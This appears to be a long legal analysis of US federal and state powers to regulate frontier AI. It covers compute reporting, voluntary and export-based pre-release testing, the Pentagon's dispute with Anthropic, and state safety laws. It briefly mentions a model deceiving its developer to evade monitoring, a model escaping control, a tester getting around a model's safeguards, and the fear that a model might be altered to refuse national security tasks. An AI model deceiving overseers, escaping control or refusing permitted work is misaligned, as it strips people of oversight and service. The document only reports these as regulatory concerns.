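No court ever ruled on any of this. The developers had little reason to sue, since the largest had promised the White House in July 2023 to share safety information anyway. Rozenshtein similarly observes that the Pentagon did not need to win in court if its threat changed Anthropic's behavior. A legally doubtful power can work for some time if the affected companies would rather comply than sue.

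Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told officials to find and undo actions that agencies had taken under it. Commerce never finalized its proposed rule, so the rule bound nobody and the new administration had nothing to repeal.

A finished rule might have outlasted the order, because Commerce runs its surveys under a 2012 delegation of the president's powers that Trump left in place. Officials would then have had to repeal the rule through the ordinary process or leave it on the books and ignore it, as they did with another Biden measure.

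### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control covering advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful models. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and a small group that included China remained largely barred from buying them. Exporters would also have needed a license to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

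This rule had a much stronger legal basis than the reporting duty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 plainly covers the export of sensitive technology, and it has no expiry date. It also exempts export rules from the usual comment process and from most ordinary lawsuits against agencies.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It promised a formal notice of repeal but did not publish one, so the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced. Supporters had no obvious way to sue, because the exemption that shielded the rule from industry lawsuits also shielded the decision to drop it.

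The Diffusion Rule therefore failed for political reasons, as the reporting duty did. It had a stronger legal basis than the duty, but both ended within four months of Trump's return to office.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress has never made the main powers of the Defense Production Act permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, so George H. W. Bush used an executive order to reproduce some of its provisions during the Gulf War. It lapsed again in October and November 2025.

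The following month Congress extended it to September 2026. The next extension was even shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the package around a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law at the start of September.

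Days later the president cited the Act as a reason not to pass new AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The same day he also said the United States already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, identified the Defense Production Act as one of those means and noted that experts consider it untested on advanced models.

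Trump had revoked the one order that used the Act to regulate AI developers, so the remark did not bring back any reporting requirements, but it could still matter in a later lawsuit. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's use of the Act already makes it harder for a company to claim that AI is outside its scope, and a second president, from the other party, has now also taken the view that the Act covers AI.

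The Act's critics want to narrow it. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would stop a president from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. That limit applies to Title I and would have little effect on a reporting duty under Title VII.

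Congress will probably renew the Act in some form, since the administration relies on it. In June 2026 Trump invoked it, citing limited munitions capacity and weak supply chains (*Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, The Jerusalem Post). But on November 30, eleven days before the deadline, Congress had not passed another stopgap. The White House had suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A new stopgap would also have to extend the Act, as the last one did.

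If the Act lapses, it would also be unclear whether a president could bring back compute reporting. The information section gives the president its powers while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward, but the expiry clause ends nearly all of Title VII, which contains that section, on the same date as the rest of the Act. A developer that received a demand for reports during a lapse would have a good reason to go to court, which no developer had in 2024.

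## Can the US government require testing before release?

A testing rule demands more of developers than a rule that they report training runs. Reporting leaves a developer in control of its model, while testing lets officials examine the model itself and possibly object to what they find. No federal law requires such testing. The government tests advanced models before release only when their developers agree, although in June 2026 it forced two models offline without any testing law.

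### Testing by consent

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the US center access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases under the new agreements, though their reviews could influence how and when a model reached the public.

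Some officials wanted more and talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order that Trump planned to sign in late May already ruled out compulsory approval, but parts of the industry still objected. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, lobbied against it overnight. The draft would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before other outside organizations. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days.

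Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model next. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite it as a source of licensing power, but they keep the powers they already hold by statute, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order.

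The administration finished the detailed framework at the start of August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on August 4. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller labs complained that they could not read it. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see the details.

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The pact therefore relies more on private auditors than on government testers. Trump called it "morally binding"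 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text suggests that Congress might one day turn the steps into law.

A developer can legally refuse to take part in any of this. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, especially once competitors have joined, and that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard. A developer that refuses also gives up its say in which partners get early access. Because the NSA's criteria are classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks.

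### Does any existing statute let a president compel testing?

Ball and Frazier argued in May 2026 that none of the three laws they considered lets the US government require testing before release. They focused mostly on the Defense Production Act. In their view, Title VII, the part Biden had used, is a mixture of supporting provisions, so it would be a strange place for Congress to put a power as large as compulsory vetting. They read its information powers as a way to examine a company's records for weak points in a supply chain.

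Ball and Frazier briefly dismissed the other two laws, the emergency law behind the 2025 tariffs and the Communications Act of 1934, because using them would stretch their meaning too far. They are probably right about the emergency law. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the word "regulate" in that law doesn't include a power to tax, and the law also protects "informational materials" from presidential control. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a model and its answers arguably belong in that category.

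Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary trial period instead of mandatory testing. The US center would test a model two or three weeks before release and warn the government's civilian cybersecurity agency if it found a serious threat. The agency's director could then judge that a major incident was imminent and use a federal response fund to help hospitals, states and others prepare. They thought developers would accept, since none would want to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping the tests. The June order followed the voluntary part of this plan but put the NSA in charge of deciding which models the order covers.

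Their list leaves out the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that the government went on to use. A president who cannot order a company to submit its model for testing might be able to forbid it to serve foreigners without a license, and could then grant the license on the condition that officials test the model. This is the best reply to Ball and Frazier. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), published three days after the government tried this approach, calls the legal framework "facially plausible".

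How plausibly the government could use export law to require testing depends on what it controls. Export law fits a model's weights best, since they are the technology itself and sending them abroad would clearly be an export. But users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried officials.

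The government could also treat some of the model's answers as exports. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks, so a working attack plan might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this could justify blocking dangerous answers, but the government would have to show that the developer's filters do not work before it could justify cutting off every foreign user.

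The weakest theory is that merely using a model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

Even on the broadest legal theory, export law is a poor way to require testing. It covers only foreign users, so a developer that could reliably separate them from Americans could keep selling in the US without submitting its model for testing.

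### The order against Fable and Mythos

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the company could not separate foreign nationals from other users, it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

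The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a working cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

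Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

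The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, shows that the department cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this citation odd because the letter applied to people from every country and named no military-intelligence use. The other provision, a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better.

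Neither provision settles whether access is an export. Inside the United States, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its rules leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. The department could respond that foreign labs copy American models by distillation, asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own on the answers. But a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code, and that possibility has never counted as a release under the rules.

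Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, sued in Washington on June 23. It called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded both the export law and the emergency law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also made the argument about informational materials. Because Congress has shielded export decisions from most ordinary lawsuits, Legion would probably have had to show that the department lacked the power altogether,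 which is harder than showing that it explained itself badly.

A second letter on June 26 let a list of approved organizations use the technology again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on June 30, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped its case, so the judge never had to decide it, as described in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm representing Legion. Anthropic appears not to have sued over the letter. Legion's reading of "release" matches the department's own past statements too closely to dismiss, but an order that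 lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before any court rules on it.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished rules

OpenAI's case left even less for a court to examine. Transformer reports that the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The plaintiff made this claim "on information and belief", meaning it thinks the claim is true but cannot yet prove it. Officials did not publicly cite any law for the delay, and nobody appears to have sued over it. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it was negotiating just after Anthropic had lost its two best models for refusing a request.

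Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed its complaint on September 1 against the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. It is seeking the text of the August framework, the names of participating companies, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not the NSA's classified thresholds. In the complaint, the group describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that courts cannot review decisions without being able to identify them.

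The suit rests on the Freedom of Information Act, so even a complete victory would make the government publish the rules but would not strike them down. The government could also withhold companies' trade secrets. Still, the text could give a later plaintiff something to challenge, particularly if it penalizes developers that drop out. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The complaint also points to a legal weakness in GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Companies that share vulnerabilities rely on a 2015 law that protects them from lawsuits. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and the Senate's stopgap bill this August extended it only to December 11, the day the Defense Production Act is also due to expire. A senior official said at the launch that without the protection the effort would be "fundamentally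 challenged". Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in mid-August, within a month of the launch, the cybersecurity agency reduced the clearinghouse to a sorting layer for an existing reporting platform.

### What the Pentagon could do to a developer that said no

The only court rulings so far on how far the government may go against an AI developer that refuses its terms come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was over autonomous weapons and surveillance, not testing. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept its products out of defense work. It had previously used the label only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws for the label, Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington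 (The Regulatory Review, *Week in Review*, 2026).

Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin found the designation "illegal and baseless". She held that officials had misread the statute, skipped required procedures and punished the company for speech that the First Amendment protects. She suspended the ruling for seven days so the government could appeal.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The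 Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The rulings concern different statutes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that a developer that refused a voluntary test could lose the government's business if officials relied on a security reason, but would have a good case if officials were punishing it for its opinions. Refusing a test is not obviously speech, so a company that stayed silent might have less protection than one that publicly criticized the program.

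### Would a testing statute survive?

Rozenshtein concluded from the Fable affair that Congress needed to write a proper framework. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. Bills that would require testing already exist.

If Congress passed a law requiring any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to give the US center access for 30 days before release, the major questions doctrine would not be an obstacle, because Congress would have clearly authorized the requirement. Developers challenging the law would have to rely on the Constitution, and no court appears to have applied the relevant rules to government testing of an AI model.

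The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical company whose owner had turned them away. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which upheld police inspections of car junkyards, allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. The government must have a substantial interest, surprise or speed must make such inspections necessary, and the statute must limit when, where and how widely inspectors may look.

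AI development probably does not qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated and said it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. The government could argue that powerful models are at least as dangerous as junkyards, but the Court also looks for a history of close regulation, and AI has almost none.

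This would not invalidate the statute, however. *Patel* struck down the Los Angeles rule because hotel owners who refused to show their guest registers risked arrest without first getting a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral official. Congress could give developers that chance at the start of the 30 days. A judge might still block broad or open-ended demands, as one did in 2019 when New York City tried to make Airbnb hand over data on its listings every month, but a test of one model before one release is much narrower.

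Developers could also invoke the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their safety data. The agency could use the data to evaluate rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data.

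The Court held that using or disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law in those years promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Using or disclosing data submitted after 1978 was not a taking, because the law then stated what the agency would do with the data, and Monsanto submitted it anyway in order to sell pesticides. The Court also held that a company whose secrets the government had taken should sue for compensation and could not simply block the program.

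A testing statute that spelled out how the center would use a model should therefore be fairly safe for models trained after it passed. Developers would have a better claim for models they had already finished. They could also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. But the Court distinguished Monsanto's case as one about safety information on hazardous products, and the results of a cyberattack test look much more like that information than like a crop.

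The danger would grow if the center published too much technical detail. In 2002 an appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving the weights on the developer's servers and keeping technical details out of public reports. The June order mentions protections for intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray notes that companies still have to negotiate the details.

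Prior restraint is the strongest challenge, because careful drafting cannot remove it entirely. If releasing a model counts as speech, any rule that makes a developer wait before release would restrain speech in advance. Courts presume that such restraints are unlawful, which is why the government could not stop newspapers in 1971 from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

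The closest precedents also come from export law. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a license before anyone could post its source code online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 two of three appeals judges in San Francisco held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. They reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas to each other, that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, and that applicants could not get a prompt hearing in court. A year later another appeals court sided with Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

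EFF, the digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that these cases helped establish that "code is speech" and applies the principle to the Fable order. The courts settled less than this suggests. The San Francisco court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The ruling in Junger's case still stands, but the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful. In 1996, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a similar dispute.

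It is also harder to argue that model weights are speech than that source code is, because programmers can read source code but nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. The government would also argue that it wanted to control what a model can do, not what it expresses. An appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument in 2001. It agreed that code is speech but let a judge stop a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

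A developer that sells access to a hosted model would probably lose its challenge to a fixed 30-day wait, though a researcher who wanted to publish weights along with the code and an explanation would have a better chance. A statute that let officials veto a release would be much more vulnerable to challenge than a fixed wait, and classified criteria like the NSA's would add to the risk, because a developer could not tell what it had to satisfy. A statute could reduce the risk by following *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Court required a film censor to decide quickly, then go to court and prove its case.

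The same body of law could eventually apply to the current voluntary framework. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The Supreme Court rejected the commission's claim that it only gave advice and held that the scheme was unlawful censorship. A developer relying on this case would need evidence that officials had threatened it, and would still have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

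## Have state AI laws held up in court?

No court has ruled on the state laws that matter most for AI safety. California, New York and Illinois require developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their largest models, and nobody appears to have sued over these laws. Developers and the Justice Department have instead challenged state laws on training data, discrimination and fake nude images. States have won early rulings in two of those cases and backed down in a third.

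### Three laws with one design

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers when it took effect on January 1, 2026 (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

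Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19 on condition that the legislature amend it. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought the Act into line with California's. The deal removed the ban on release, which was the duty most open to a prior restraint challenge.

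Illinois enacted the third of these laws on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

All three laws use the same definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, but the states also count operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

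The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

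The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and review it at least once a year. The plan describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send state officials a summary of any risk assessment of the models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents, which include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

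The company chooses what goes into the plan. California cannot reject a plan as too weak, but it can fine a company for breaking its own promises.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration with the state from January 1, 2027; safety plan and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
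| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developers pay the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |

The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois column on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In every state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. These penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

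Each legislature wrote the compute threshold into the statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them. This stops an official from quietly exempting everyone, but it also makes updates slower.

AI companies have had little reason to sue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Large developers were already publishing safety plans. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework these laws share as the basis for a national standard.

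### Washington's campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a budget bill. Senators softened the ban into a condition on new broadband money, then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. Later attempts also failed, so on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, stresses that a president generally cannot cancel state laws and that the order did not try to. Instead, it told federal officials to use their existing powers. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states with laws on that list. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission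 (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The signed version dropped both passages. Bullock, who works at LawAI, inferred from this that an attack on SB 53 had gone from virtually certain to probable.

The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, according to the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but the department had not released it by late April.

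The threat to withhold grants is probably the administration's strongest means of putting pressure on states. Congress set aside $42.45 billion in 2021 to extend fast internet access, and the administration has since frozen an estimated $21 billion or more that states planned to spend on things other than building networks. Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce list could lose their shares of the frozen money.

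Bullock thinks states would have a decent chance in court, because Congress specified how to divide the broadband money and said nothing about AI. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for similarly tying its grants to help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the Commerce Department's decisions unusually hard to overturn, requiring something like fraud or misconduct. Even a state that won might go without the money for several years.

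The threat matters least to the states that have passed frontier laws. California's share of the program was about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of one year's state budget. A poorer rural state has much more to lose. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order helped to roll back or narrow AI legislation in several states, including Colorado and Utah, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 the sponsor of the Illinois bill, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, Fortune (2026) reported.

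### When federal law displaces state law

Congress can preempt a state law by saying so. Even if Congress hasn't said so, courts can find a state law preempted if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal rules cover the subject so completely that they leave no room for state rules. Because there are few federal rules on AI, a company would struggle to show any of these for SB 53.

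Older federal laws can still override some state AI laws. In August 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento struck down a California law that required large websites to remove deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The same judge struck down a companion law, which restricted the deepfakes themselves, for violating the First Amendment.

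A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given it. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Bullock notes that even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, thinks it highly unlikely that the FCC could preempt state AI laws. In a close precedent from 2019, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, which make internet providers treat all traffic alike. The FCC had just disclaimed the authority to impose such rules itself, and the court held that the agency could not stop states from acting where it had no authority. California later enforced its net neutrality law.

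The three frontier laws would also yield fairly easily to a new federal law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so a developer would not need to have the whole Act struck down. Each law also lets developers satisfy state requirements by meeting equivalent federal ones that state officials have recognized. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* suggests that these provisions make a court less likely to find implied preemption under a future federal law. Illinois accepts only a federal regime that includes independent audits, so its law is the most likely of the three to conflict with a weaker national standard.

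On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make the three states' approach federal law. Proposals in Congress also include a three-year suspension of state AI laws.

### Cantaloupes, pork and the Commerce Clause

Opponents can also argue that a state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause by interfering too much with trade between states. The doctrine mainly prohibits protectionism, and courts nearly always strike down laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders. None of the frontier laws does this. SB 53 falls largely on California's own companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

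Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts strike down even a state law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name, instead of trucking them 31 miles to its packing plant in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona because the state's only interest was the reputation of its fruit. The Court remarked that a safety law would have been a different matter.

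*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made it harder to challenge a state law for its effects in other states. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and raise almost none of it, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The pork producers admitted that the law did not discriminate against other states, but they argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Court rejected any general rule against laws with that effect and upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit, 5–4. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives.

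The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test. Three of the five in the majority thought judges could not sensibly weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs. The other two, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the producers had failed to show a large enough burden on interstate trade. Those two and the four dissenters, six justices in all, still accepted the test.

In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI startups, made the best-known argument against state AI laws on this ground. According to Bullock, the firm relied on *Pike*, arguing that laws such as the RAISE Act burden a national market and are unlikely to make the state's own residents much safer, so the burden outweighs the benefit.

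Bullock replies that the second half of this argument is a policy judgment, and that New York's legislators weighed the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. A court that sided with the investors would be doing what Gorsuch warned against. Bullock also complains that people who make the argument tend to cite the *Ross* dissents and ignore the majority. Bullock concedes that some state AI laws could still fail, such as one that exempted local developers.

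Bullock is probably right about the three frontier laws, but *Ross* protects states less than the reply implies, because the *Pike* balancing test survived that decision. A stronger reason to agree with Bullock is that the laws impose only a small burden. Startups, which the investors worry about most, fall below the $500 million threshold, and the largest developers would mostly be writing down what they already do.

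The complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws would be more serious if the laws contradicted each other. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois safety law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards. The three frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A developer can meet every deadline by reporting an incident to all three states within 72 hours of discovering it. But each new state law adds some risk of a conflict. If one state required developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests and another required them to keep the results secret, the mudguard case would be a good precedent for a challenge.

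As a further precaution, New York limited its Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, this may give the Act a better chance in court than SB 53, which has no such limit. In practice the limit excludes very few models, since nearly every commercial model has users in New York.

### Can a state make a company publish a safety plan?

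The First Amendment is the more serious threat to these laws, because a First Amendment challenge doesn't depend on how heavy a burden the law imposes. When a law compels speech, judges normally apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The state has to prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no milder measure would work.

Businesses get less First Amendment protection when a state requires them to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose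 and not unduly burdensome.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court narrowed that exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Five justices held that the *Zauderer* rule did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centers to say in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this requirement too burdensome even under *Zauderer*. The majority added that it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

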